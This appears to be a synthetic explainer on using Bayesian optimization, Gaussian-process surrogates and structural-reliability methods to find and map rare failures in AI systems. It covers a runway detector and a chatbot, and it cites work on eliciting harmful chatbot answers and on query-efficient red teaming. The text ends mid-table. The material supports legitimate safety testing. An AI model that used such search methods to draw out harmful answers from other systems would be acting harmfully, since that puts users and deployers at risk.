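# Bayesian optimization for finding rare harmful configurations of AI systems

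## Why is random testing not enough to find rare failures?

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a function when each evaluation is slow or expensive. It fits a fast statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions to choose where to evaluate next. The function can be the accuracy of a machine-learning model or the strength of an alloy. When the function measures how badly an AI system behaves, the method becomes a form of safety testing that searches for the conditions under which the system does harm. Testers often combine it with other methods, many of them developed for structural engineering, that estimate how often such conditions occur in real use.

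The simpler alternative is to test at random, drawing conditions as they would occur in real use and counting the failures. This works well for a system that fails often, but it is too slow to be practical for most testers when a system fails only once in a million uses.

### A runway detector and a chatbot

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests a neural network that helps an autonomous aircraft work out its position while landing. The network predicts where the corners of the runway are in images from the aircraft's forward camera. The team generated the images in a flight simulator, varying the glide angle (the slope of the descent) from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles.

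A *configuration* x is one complete setting of everything the tester can vary. Here it is a pair of numbers, such as 3 degrees and 2 nautical miles. The *harm score* h(x) measures how badly the system behaves at x, and a *failure* is any configuration whose score reaches a threshold t. The runway detector has a crude harm score, which is 1 if the network misses the runway and 0 if it finds it, with t set at 1.

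Many systems allow a finer score than pass or fail. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Recording how close the aircraft came is more useful than recording only whether this happened, because a pass at 600 feet and a pass at six miles both count as safe, but only the close one gives the tester a clue about where to test next.

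Some configurations are much more common than others in real use, and the *operating distribution* p(x) gives the probability of each. Moss and colleagues assumed that glide angles follow a bell curve centered on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and they gave short distances more weight than long ones. An approach steeper than 5 degrees then has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, so a tester drawing from p(x) would need roughly 30,000 tests to expect one. Spreading the tests evenly over the range of angles would put a third of them above 5 degrees. Moss and colleagues warn that their estimate of the failure probability depends heavily on p(x). Real flight data would give a better p(x) than their assumed curves.

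The failing configurations form patches when plotted on a map with angle on one axis and distance on the other. Each connected patch is a *failure region*, and a small one that lies apart from the others is a *failure pocket*. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how pockets escape notice. Engineers often use a simplified model to work out which conditions are safe, such as the combinations of speed and gap that let a car stop when the car ahead brakes hard. Real sensors and disturbances are more complicated than the model, so a region that is safe in the model can still contain failure pockets.

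For a language model, the configuration is the prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five models trained to refuse. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as a failure.

Unlike the runway detector, a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered each request once by picking the most likely next word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. So a failure can be rare because the prompt is rare, or because an ordinary prompt only occasionally draws a bad answer. In *Forecasting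 Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this by giving each prompt an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. This probability can serve as the prompt's harm score. The operating distribution is harder to supply, because nobody can write a formula for what people type into a chatbot. A developer has at best a sample of past conversations.

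Both examples are *black-box testing*, in which the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. The alternative is to analyze the system's internals. Corso and colleagues note that this kind of analysis can prove that no failure exists and has succeeded on small neural networks, but does not scale to networks with millions or billions of parameters.

### Three tasks and an adversary

"Testing for safety" covers three different jobs. In the terms above, the survey by Corso and colleagues defines them as follows:

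- Falsification: find any x with h(x) ≥ t.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x with h(x) ≥ t, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: find the chance that a configuration drawn from p(x) has h(x) ≥ t. This is the *failure probability*, written p with no x after it.

Falsification is enough for an engineer who wants a bug to fix, but an authority deciding whether an aircraft may fly needs the failure probability. Moss and colleagues point out that estimating this probability well also gives the other two results, since it builds up a picture of all the failures, including which is most likely. The reverse does not hold. Falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki,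 Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024).

The literature often calls the search an adversary. In Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, an adversary disturbs a simulated world to make the system fail, by adding sensor noise, changing the weather or steering the other cars. The adversary is the procedure that picks the configurations, and need not involve a person with a motive. The name fits because, unlike real weather and traffic, these configurations are chosen to raise the harm score.

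Such a procedure can end up testing conditions that hardly ever occur in real operation. The simulator let Moss and colleagues test the runway detector outside the normal flight envelope, and one of the landing approaches they illustrate is potentially dangerous to fly. Missing the runway there is a real failure, but fixing it may protect almost nobody. A common remedy, described by Corso and colleagues, is to reward the search for likelihood as well as harm. In our notation, the search then maximizes h(x) + λp(x), where the tester chooses λ. A large λ keeps the search close to everyday conditions.

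A search for the worst configuration returns a single configuration, which isn't enough to estimate how often the system fails. That frequency depends on the whole set of failing configurations and their total probability. For example, imaginary Chatbot A always gives a harmful answer to one prompt, which makes up a millionth of its traffic, and never to any other. Imaginary Chatbot B has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt. Over a million queries, each chatbot produces one harmful answer on average and has about a 63% chance of producing at least one. A search for the worst prompt could find the one responsible for all of Chatbot A's failures, but it would find nothing worth reporting on Chatbot B, because every prompt is equally likely to cause a failure.

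Jones and colleagues define *worst-query risk* as the highest elicitation probability among a given number of queries, and *aggregate risk* as the chance that at least one of those queries produces the behavior. Which matters more depends on whether users intend harm. If they don't, aggregate risk is a fair measure of how likely harm is. But a hostile user who discovers Chatbot A's one bad prompt can send it repeatedly and post it online, and then the operating distribution measured last month no longer applies. The same user would need about a million attempts to get one harmful answer out of Chatbot B. Deliberate misuse is therefore a stronger reason than accidents to search for the worst case, while accidents are a stronger reason to estimate how often failures occur.

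### The cost of sampling at random

Random testing estimates the failure probability in the most direct way. Draw n configurations from the operating distribution, test each one, count the failures k, and report k/n. Each test is a biased coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p, so a single test has variance p(1−p), and the average of n independent tests has variance p(1−p)/n. The square root of that is the typical size of the error. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

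relative error = √((1−p)/(np))

Beck and Zuev (2015) go through this derivation in *Rare Event Simulation* for structures such as a bridge in an earthquake or an aircraft in turbulence. The error is divided by p because absolute error is misleading when p is tiny. Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million and a tester runs 1,000 tests. Almost certainly none of them fails, so the estimate is zero. That estimate is off by only one millionth, but it is useless because the error is as large as p itself. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) makes the same point in general form, noting that a small random sample is likely to give an estimate of zero, which is a large error relative to p.

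When p is small, 1−p is nearly 1, so the relative error is approximately 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends only on that number. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p tests. If p is one in a million, that is about 100 million tests.

The table shows the formula's result for four values of p. The first, 0.0058, is Moss and colleagues' estimate of the runway detector's failure probability.

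| Failure probability | Failures expected in 1,000 tests | Tests needed for 10% relative error | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0058 (runway detector) | 5.8 | about 17,000 | about 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 100 million | 3 years |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001 | 100 billion | about 3,200 years |

A detailed simulation of a bridge or an aircraft takes longer than one second per test. Short prompts can be tested faster than that because computers can run them in parallel, and a large developer could probably afford to run 100 million of them. But the developer would also have to judge 100 million answers, and repeat both steps after every change to the model.

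Ordinary safety evaluations are much smaller than that. Jones and colleagues observe that test sets for language models usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that its user base has since grown to more than 1 billion people. At the 2025 volume, a failure probability of one in a million would mean 2,500 harmful answers a day. The 100 million tests a developer would need to measure that rate properly equal about an hour of traffic. This gap would remain even if the test prompts matched real use perfectly, because it comes only from the difference in the number of queries.

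Beck and Zuev stress that, for a given number of tests, the accuracy of random sampling depends only on p, not on how many settings the tester can vary or on the shape of the failure region, which could even be a fractal. A failure pocket far from all the others is tested, on average, in proportion to its probability, whether or not anyone suspected it was there. Faster methods give up part of this advantage when they steer their tests toward settings that look dangerous.

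### Tuning and reliability

Random sampling wastes nearly all of its tests on cases the system handles correctly, which is the argument for steering the search toward failures. Of 999 random tests of the runway detector, about 993 would be successful detections, most of them on very similar approaches near 3 degrees. The directed search that Moss and colleagues ran found 571 failures in the same number of tests. The possible reduction in tests grows as failures get rarer. Random sampling needs a number of tests proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of failure. *Safe Start* (2026) notes that with a well-designed sampling scheme, the number can in favorable cases grow only with the logarithm of 1/p.

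Two fields separately developed methods for steering a search. In machine learning, Bayesian optimization became popular for tuning hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. Trying one setting means training a whole model, so developers wanted to find a good setting in a few dozen trials. A safety tester can use the same search to look for the worst configuration instead of the best.

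Structural engineers began by estimating the probability that a building would fail in a future earthquake, and each trial required a heavy computation on a detailed model of the structure. Their version of the harm score, the *limit-state function* g(x) = t − h(x), reverses the sign to measure how much margin is left, so failure means g(x) ≤ 0. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, now brings the two traditions together by treating falsification and failure probability estimation within one framework.

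In both traditions, tests are expensive, so each result should influence the choice of the next test. Random sampling ignores earlier results and draws the 900th test from the same distribution as the first. But if the runway detector misses a runway at 5 degrees and 2 nautical miles, it will probably miss it at 5.1 degrees too, and a tester who uses that fact can skip many tests. This inference assumes that neighboring configurations behave alike, which is reasonable for glide angles but much less so for prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

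## How does Bayesian optimization choose the next test?

Bayesian optimization uses the assumption that neighboring configurations behave alike to calculate which one to test next. The tester fits a *surrogate*, a statistical model of the harm score that takes little compute to run, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the score of every untested configuration and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An *acquisition function* combines the two into one number for each configuration, and the tester picks the configuration with the highest number.

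Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, sets out the loop. For a safety tester it runs like this:

1. Test a few configurations spread over the whole space, often at random.
2. Fit the surrogate to their harm scores.
3. Find the configuration with the highest acquisition value.
4. Test the system there.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

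Step 3 is itself a search, but it uses only the surrogate, so it requires no tests. Frazier recommends Bayesian optimization for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate, when you can run at most a few hundred evaluations and usually have no more than 20 settings to vary. The runway detector fits easily because it has only two settings, but prompts require additional techniques.

### Predicting the untested configurations

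The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. It gives every configuration a bell curve of possible harm scores, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). It also links the curves, so that a result at one configuration shifts the predictions at others. The *kernel* k(x, x′) sets the strength of the link between x and x′. A very common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

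Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two configurations and s² is the variance of the harm score before any testing. The *length scale* ℓ controls how quickly the correlation between harm scores falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 for two configurations one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales, and 0.01 at three.

Suppose the tester has run n tests and listed their scores in a column y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between every pair of tests, and c the column of kernel values between a new configuration x and each test. If the expected score before testing is zero everywhere, the predictions given by Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, are:

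μ(x) = cᵀK⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀK⁻¹c

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores, in which nearby tests generally count for more. The K⁻¹ factor keeps a cluster of almost identical tests from counting several times over. The variance is its value before testing minus the part the tests explain. The second formula doesn't include the scores y, so with the kernel fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which configurations the tester has tried, and a harmful result reduces it as much as a harmless one would.

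A minimal example has one setting, a length scale and variance of 1, and a single test, which gave a harm score of 0.8 at x = 0. Then K is the number 1, and the formulas reduce to μ(x) = 0.8 exp(−x²/2) and σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²). At x = 1, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.795. At x = 3, the values are 0.009 and 1.00, almost the same as before the test.

### Choosing between a likely failure and an unknown

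The second test could go to x = 1, where the predicted harm is higher, or to x = 3, about which the tester knows almost nothing. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) explains why neither predicted harm nor uncertainty is enough alone to choose the next test. A search that always tests where predicted harm is highest tends to get stuck on a minor peak, while one that always tests where uncertainty is greatest wastes tests on places where a high score is unlikely.

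The *upper confidence bound* adds the two together:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

It gives high scores to configurations that could plausibly be very bad, and the tester chooses the weight κ. In the example, κ = 2 gives 2.08 at x = 1 and 2.01 at x = 3, so the next test is at x = 1. With κ = 3, the values are 2.87 and 3.01, so the next test is at x = 3. The choice changes at κ ≈ 2.3. If the search could pick any x, it would pick 1.41 with κ = 2 and 1.65 with κ = 3, because a larger weight moves it further from the points already tested.

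*Expected improvement* rewards beating the record. Let h⁺ be the highest harm score found so far. A test that scores above h⁺ earns the difference, any other test earns nothing, and the acquisition value is the average earnings under the surrogate's bell curve:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − h⁺)Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − h⁺)/σ(x)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z. Unlike the upper confidence bound, this rule has no weight to set.

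*Thompson sampling* draws a random function from the Gaussian process and places the next test at the function's peak. The function is one possible harm-score curve that fits the tests so far. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) explains that this is equivalent to choosing each location with the probability that it is the true optimum. For example, a configuration with a 10% chance of being the most harmful has a 10% chance of being tested next.

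The table applies all three rules to the one-test example, with x = 1 and x = 3 as the only candidates.

| | x = 1 | x = 3 | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | 2.08 | 2.01 | x = 1 |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 3 | 2.87 | 3.01 | x = 3 |
| Expected improvement over 0.8 | 0.184 | 0.122 | x = 1 |
| Thompson sampling, chance of selection | 66% | 34% | usually x = 1 |

Testers often set κ by judgment, but Srinivas and colleagues derived a schedule for it and proved that a search using this schedule has *no regret*. Regret is the gap between the highest score that exists and the score of the configuration tested, and its average over all tests shrinks toward zero. The highest score found therefore approaches that of the true worst case. The proof assumes that the tester has the right kernel. If the tester has 1,000 candidate configurations and accepts a 10% chance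 that this guarantee fails, the schedule gives κ = 4.4 at the first test and 6.2 by the hundredth.

### From Kushner to hyperparameter tuning

Brochu and colleagues trace the method to Harold Kushner, who in 1964 was looking for the maximum of a function of one variable. His rule was to test the point most likely to beat the best result so far. This favors a nearly certain but tiny gain over a large but doubtful one, so Kushner added a minimum margin of improvement. The margin is hard to set. If it is too small, the search almost exhausts the area around its best point before looking elsewhere, and if it is too large, the search is slow to refine anything it finds.

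In the 1970s Jonas Mockus and colleagues in the Soviet Union extended the approach to several variables and introduced expected improvement, which accounts for the size of the gain as well as its probability. Meanwhile, geostatisticians were interpolating between measurements with nearly the same statistical model, called *kriging* after the South African Danie Krige. In 1998 Donald Jones and colleagues combined this kind of model with expected improvement in an algorithm called Efficient Global Optimization, which brought the method to a much wider audience. Thompson sampling is older than all of these, and *Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (2024) credits it to a 1933 paper.

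Machine learning researchers began using Bayesian optimization seriously after *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) used it to tune nine hyperparameters of a small image classifier. An expert had carefully tuned the same network to 18% error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and Bayesian optimization reduced the error to 14.98%.

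### What the length scale assumes

Snoek and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the kernel. They called functions drawn from the squared-exponential kernel "unrealistically smooth" and switched to a kernel from the Matérn family, which allows rougher functions. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues used an even rougher Matérn kernel, k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), where ℓ is the length scale. When two configurations are a tenth of a length scale apart, the correlation between their values is 0.90 under this kernel and 0.995 under the squared-exponential, so this kernel lets neighboring configurations differ more.

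Every kernel needs a length scale, and for rare failures this is the most important assumption. In the one-test example, a second test at x = 1 gives 0.485, exactly as predicted. Halfway between the two tests, at x = 0.5, the surrogate now predicts 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.17. Suppose a score of 2 or more counts as a failure, and the score jumps to 2 in a pocket 0.02 wide around x = 0.5. Both tests miss the pocket. Under the surrogate, a score of 2 at x = 0.5 is more than seven standard deviations above the prediction, and the probability of a score that high is below one in a trillion. Further tests at 0.4 and 0.6 would also miss the pocket, and would reduce the standard deviation at x = 0.5 even more.

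With a length scale of 0.1 and the same two tests, the model would predict a score of 0 at x = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a score of 2 or more would then be about 2%, high enough to make that point worth testing eventually. In choosing a length scale, the tester is in effect assuming how narrow a failure region can be, and has to do so before finding the region.

Testers usually set the length scale to the value that makes the observed scores most probable. This fails when the function is smooth where they have tested and rough elsewhere. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024) show this failure in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, using a function with a narrow hidden peak at x = 0.3. After five tests, the fitted length scale was too long, and the search kept choosing x = 1. A search with the right length scale found the peak from the same five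 tests.

*Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to safety testing. The goal was to find a design that performs well on average over its worst conditions. Some designs had a sharp ridge of bad outcomes within a narrow band of conditions. A surrogate with a length scale of 0.04 captured the ridge. With a length scale of 3, the surrogate smoothed the ridge away, and the recommended design was nearly the worst available. The fitting software can matter too. In *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), two standard numerical optimizers returned substantially different length scales for the same fitting problem.

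A very short length scale wastes most of the information from each test, so the search has to test many more places. In *ALABI* (2026), length scales set far too short produced predictions that oscillated between the data points, with much wider uncertainty bands. Ziomek and colleagues' bound on regret contains a term that grows as 1/ℓᵈ, where ℓ is the length scale and d is the number of settings. Halving the length scale multiplies that term by 4 with two settings and by about 1,000 with ten.

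Several methods try to balance the two errors. Snoek and colleagues average the acquisition function over many length scales that fit the data. Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019), shrink the length scale steadily during the search, which guarantees that it eventually becomes short enough. Ziomek and colleagues argue that the length scale then keeps shrinking, which makes the search explore far too much, so their own method adds shorter length scales while still considering the longer ones. Margraf and colleagues start from a list of candidate surrogates and discard those that the results contradict, but their guarantee holds only if the list includes a correct one. All of these methods use extra tests to avoid missing narrow features, but none can infer that a pocket exists from tests whose results it did not affect.

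### Fitting costs, yes/no results and noise

Computing K⁻¹ takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of tests makes each fit take eight times as long. This hardly matters for the few hundred tests that Frazier has in mind. At 100,000 tests, K has 10 billion entries and fills about 80 gigabytes of memory at standard precision. This is a problem for testing language models, because the tests are easy to run in large numbers. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) avoided it by fitting the Gaussian process to a well-spread subset of their tests. Others use approximate Gaussian processes, which summarize the data with a smaller set of points.

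The formulas above also assume a score on a continuous scale, but the runway detector returns only 0 or 1. One solution is to assume a hidden continuous score that an S-shaped curve converts into a probability of failure. The exact formulas then no longer hold, so testers use approximations. As a shortcut, Moss and colleagues moved each 0 and 1 slightly inward, converted the results to log-odds, fitted an ordinary Gaussian process to those, and converted its predictions back into probabilities. Rare failures make any such model harder to fit. *Bayesian optimisation of poloidal field coil positions in tokamaks* (2025), which uses a pass/fail classifier to design fusion reactors, warns that data dominated by one outcome can produce a poor classifier.

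The upper confidence bound also works poorly with yes/no results, as Fauvel and Chalk (2021) found in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*. Suppose a configuration's hidden score has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Under their S-shaped curve, it has a 98% chance of failing. The upper confidence bound on the hidden score is high, which favors testing that configuration, although the result is almost certain and would provide very little information. Fauvel and Chalk apply the bound to the probability of failure instead. They count only the uncertainty that more tests could remove, and leave out the randomness that would remain even if the tester knew the probability exactly.

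Testers call that second kind of randomness noise, and language models have plenty of it because the same prompt can produce different answers. The standard way to handle noise is to add its variance to the diagonal of K. In the one-test example, a noise variance of 0.25 changes the prediction at x = 0 from exactly 0.8 to 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so repeating the test becomes worthwhile. Expected improvement also needs a change, because a single score inflated by noise could set a record that no later test beats. Brochu and colleagues replace the highest observed score with the highest predicted mean among the tested configurations.

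Frazier notes that almost all work on Bayesian optimization assumes the same noise variance everywhere. This assumption fails when each test records only whether a single chatbot answer is harmful. If a prompt draws a harmful answer with probability r, the variance of one result is r(1 − r), which is 0.25 for r = 0.5 and about 0.001 for r = 0.001. A more serious problem is that a prompt with r = 0.001 will almost always pass a single test, so it looks the same as a prompt that never draws a harmful answer.

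### One maximum or many failures

Even with a good surrogate, standard acquisition functions steer testing toward the highest harm score, while most safety testers need to find all the failure regions, including the milder ones.

Suppose a failure is any score of 0.7 or more, and the search has already found a configuration that scores 0.95. One candidate for the next test lies in an unexplored area, with a predicted score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so it has a 98% chance of revealing a new failure region. The other candidate is right beside the known failure, with a predicted score of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Expected improvement is about 0.00002 for the first and 0.004 for the second, which is 200 times higher because only the second has a reasonable chance of beating 0.95. The search therefore chooses the second.

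The mismatch is complete for a system that only passes or fails, because the first missed runway has the maximum score of 1 and an optimizer designed only to find the maximum would stop there. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) makes a similar point about systems that fail at random. A tester who knew every configuration's probability of failure and wanted to see a failure as soon as possible would keep running the configuration most likely to fail.

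The upper confidence bound is somewhat better in this respect. In a comparison by Brochu and colleagues, expected improvement led to no more tests in one region once that region offered little chance of a new record, while the upper confidence bound led to continued exploration there. But its no-regret guarantee still concerns the maximum, and every test of a milder failure adds to the regret, however many users that failure would affect.

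The remedy is to keep the Gaussian process and change what the search rewards. In *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization*, Maus, Wu and colleagues (2022) look for a set of high-scoring solutions that differ from one another by at least a user-defined amount. They developed the method for tasks such as drug design, where chemists want alternatives in case the best molecule proves unsafe. Lee and colleagues, who test language models, penalize prompts that resemble failures already found. Moss and colleagues stopped searching for a maximum and wrote acquisition functions that explore uncertain areas, trace the edges of failure regions and sample inside them.

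## How can a search map a whole failure region instead of one worst case?

To map a failure region, a search has to find its edge, the set of configurations where the harm score h(x) equals the threshold t. A tester who knows every edge can tell whether any configuration fails without testing it. The severity of the failures inside doesn't matter for this purpose, so the most useful tests are those whose pass-or-fail result is hardest to predict.

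Engineers work with the limit-state function g(x) = t − h(x), which is zero on the boundary of the failure region and negative inside it. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, point out that estimating the failure probability requires only the sign of g. A surrogate can therefore have large errors in the size of g over most of the space and still give the right probability if it gets the sign right.

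### One point and a straight edge

The first-order reliability method, which dates from the 1970s, reduces the whole edge to a single point. It first rescales the settings so that each independently follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The runway detector's glide angle has mean 3 degrees and standard deviation 0.5, so an angle of 5 degrees becomes (5 − 3)/0.5 = 4. In the new coordinates, probability density depends only on distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows, so the failing configuration nearest the origin is the most probable one. Engineers call it the *design point*, and its distance from the origin is the *reliability index*, β.

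To find the design point, the engineer replaces g with a linear approximation, moves to the nearest point where the approximation equals zero, and repeats until the point settles. The method then treats the edge as flat, so that failure means going further than β in one particular direction. Every direction has a standard normal distribution, which gives

p ≈ Φ(−β)

If the runway detector failed on every approach steeper than 5 degrees and on no others, β would be 4 and the formula would give 3 in 100,000. That answer would be exact because the edge of the failure region would be flat.

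If a system with two settings fails whenever the rescaled configuration is more than 4 from the origin in any direction, the formula still gives 3 in 100,000, but the true probability is e⁻⁸, or 34 in 100,000. The method works when a single failure region holds nearly all the failure probability and its edge is nearly flat around the design point. A second-order version allows for curvature, but Li, Geng and Chen (2023), in *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis*, warn that both versions struggle with systems that can fail in several ways. Both versions also require the slope of g, and a pass/fail score like the runway detector's has no usable slope.

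### Safe, failing or undecided

*Level-set estimation* uses a Gaussian process to follow an edge of any shape. Bryan and colleagues proposed an early rule for choosing the tests, called *straddle*, in 2005. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, give it as

straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|

The value is positive when the 95% interval around the prediction contains the threshold, and the next test goes where it is highest.

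In 2013 Gotovos and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for sorting configurations. Each configuration has an interval of plausible scores, which never grows because the procedure keeps only the values that every round so far has allowed. A configuration counts as failing once its whole interval is above the threshold t, and as safe once the whole interval is below t. Until then it is undecided, and its ambiguity is the distance from t to the nearer end of its interval. The procedure next tests the configuration with the largest ambiguity. With t = 0.7, an interval from 0.5 to 1.0 extends 0.2 below t and 0.3 above it, so its ambiguity is 0.2.

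Gotovos and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many tests the procedure needs. After that many tests, with high probability, any configurations it still misclassifies have scores within a chosen tolerance of the threshold. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this proof covers only a finite list of configurations, and that straddle has no such proof. To apply the proof to continuous settings, a tester would have to lay a grid over them without knowing in advance how fine it should be.

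Their own method needs no grid. It picks the configuration with the largest value of σ(x)/max(ε, |μ(x) − t|), where ε is a small number set by the tester. After enough tests, any given configuration labeled failing or safe is labeled correctly with probability at least 2Φ(b) − 1, where b is the confidence level the tester chose (about 95% for b = 2). Any given configuration still undecided has a score within 2ε of the threshold, with the same probability. This can take many tests. If the harm score has a standard deviation of 1 before testing, the condition in the proof implies at least (b/ε)² tests, or 1,600 for b = 2 and ε = 0.05. The map may be accurate much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

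Like the no-regret proof, these guarantees depend on having the right kernel. *Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation* (2021) makes the usual assumption that the unknown function was drawn from the tester's own Gaussian process, so its guarantee offers little protection against a pocket much narrower than the length scale. In *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) prove a result that holds even when the kernel is wrong, but it applies to a finite grid as the number of tests grows without limit, so a tester with a few hundred tests can't rely on it.

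Zanette and colleagues also show how the classification rule should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. They count a configuration as above the threshold only if μ − 1.96σ > t, which requires 97.5% confidence. This is the best rule if wrongly including a configuration is 39 times as bad as wrongly leaving one out. The rule makes sense when a high score is good. With a harm score, the worse mistake is to call a failing configuration safe, so the tester should call a configuration safe only if μ + 1.96σ < t.

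Each additional setting makes a failure region much harder to map, because the volume to search grows exponentially with the number of settings. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) uses one acquisition function to search the whole space and another to refine promising areas near the threshold.

### AK-MCS

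Reliability engineers usually want the map in order to calculate a failure probability, so they need it to be accurate mainly where configurations are likely to occur. Their standard method is AK-MCS, short for active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation, which Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Test a small number of configurations, often about a dozen, spread over the space.
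2. Draw a large random pool of configurations from the operating distribution, without testing them.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the results and predict the mean and standard deviation of g at every point in the pool.
4. Calculate U(x) = |mean of g|/(standard deviation of g) for each point.
5. If the smallest U is below 2, test that point and go back to step 3.
6. Once every U is at least 2, estimate the failure probability as the share of the pool with a predicted g at or below zero.

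In *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models*, Schöbi and Sudret (2017) applied a version of AK-MCS to a two-setting function with a failure probability of 0.00168. Over 50 repetitions, it used an average of 14.7 tests, including the initial 12, and its average estimate was 0.00167. The estimates varied by about 2.5%. Random testing would need nearly a million tests to be that precise. Schöbi and Sudret attribute the low number of tests to the smooth shape of the failure region's edge.

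The threshold of 2 comes from the surrogate's normal distribution for g at each point. AK-MCS labels a point as safe or failing by the sign of the predicted mean, and the label is wrong if the true g has the opposite sign. The mean is U standard deviations from zero, so the chance of a wrong label is the tail probability beyond zero, Φ(−U). This is 2.3% for U = 2 and 0.13% for U = 3.

That 2.3% is only as reliable as the surrogate. In the earlier example of a narrow pocket between two tests, U is about 7.6 in the middle of the pocket, so AK-MCS would accept the surrogate's prediction there and miss the failure.

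The rule also limits the chance of error at each point, but it doesn't directly limit the error in the failure probability. In a pool of a million points where 100 fail, if every point had a U of exactly 2, the surrogate's error probabilities would imply about 23,000 wrong labels. In practice, most points are far from the edge and have a much larger U, and Moustapha and colleagues report that the rule is extremely conservative and leads to unnecessary tests. Schöbi and Sudret instead calculate the failure probability twice more, once with every prediction shifted two standard deviations toward failure and once with the same shift toward safety. They stop when the two results differ by at most 5% of the main estimate.

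When failures are very rare, the pool has to be very large. Li and colleagues require the relative error from random sampling to be below 5%, which takes about 400 failing points. If the failure probability is one in a million, the pool needs about 400 million points, and the surrogate has to predict all of them again after every test. A smaller pool might contain no failing points. Li and colleagues therefore choose tests without a pool, using an optimizer to search for low values of U anywhere within six standard deviations of the origin. They draw the large random sample only once, after the surrogate is finished.

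### How the selection rules differ

The *expected feasibility function* (EFF), which Bichon and colleagues introduced in 2008, is an alternative to U. A configuration gets a credit of 2σ − |g| when |g| is below 2σ and zero otherwise, so the credit is largest when g is zero. EFF is the average credit under the surrogate's bell curve. Because the credit scales with σ, EFF favors configurations where the surrogate is uncertain in absolute terms.

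The table compares the rules on four candidates, with a threshold of 0.7 and a highest score so far of 0.95. The first two come from the earlier example in which expected improvement kept returning to a known failure. Bold marks each rule's choice.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Straddle | U (lowest wins) | EFF |
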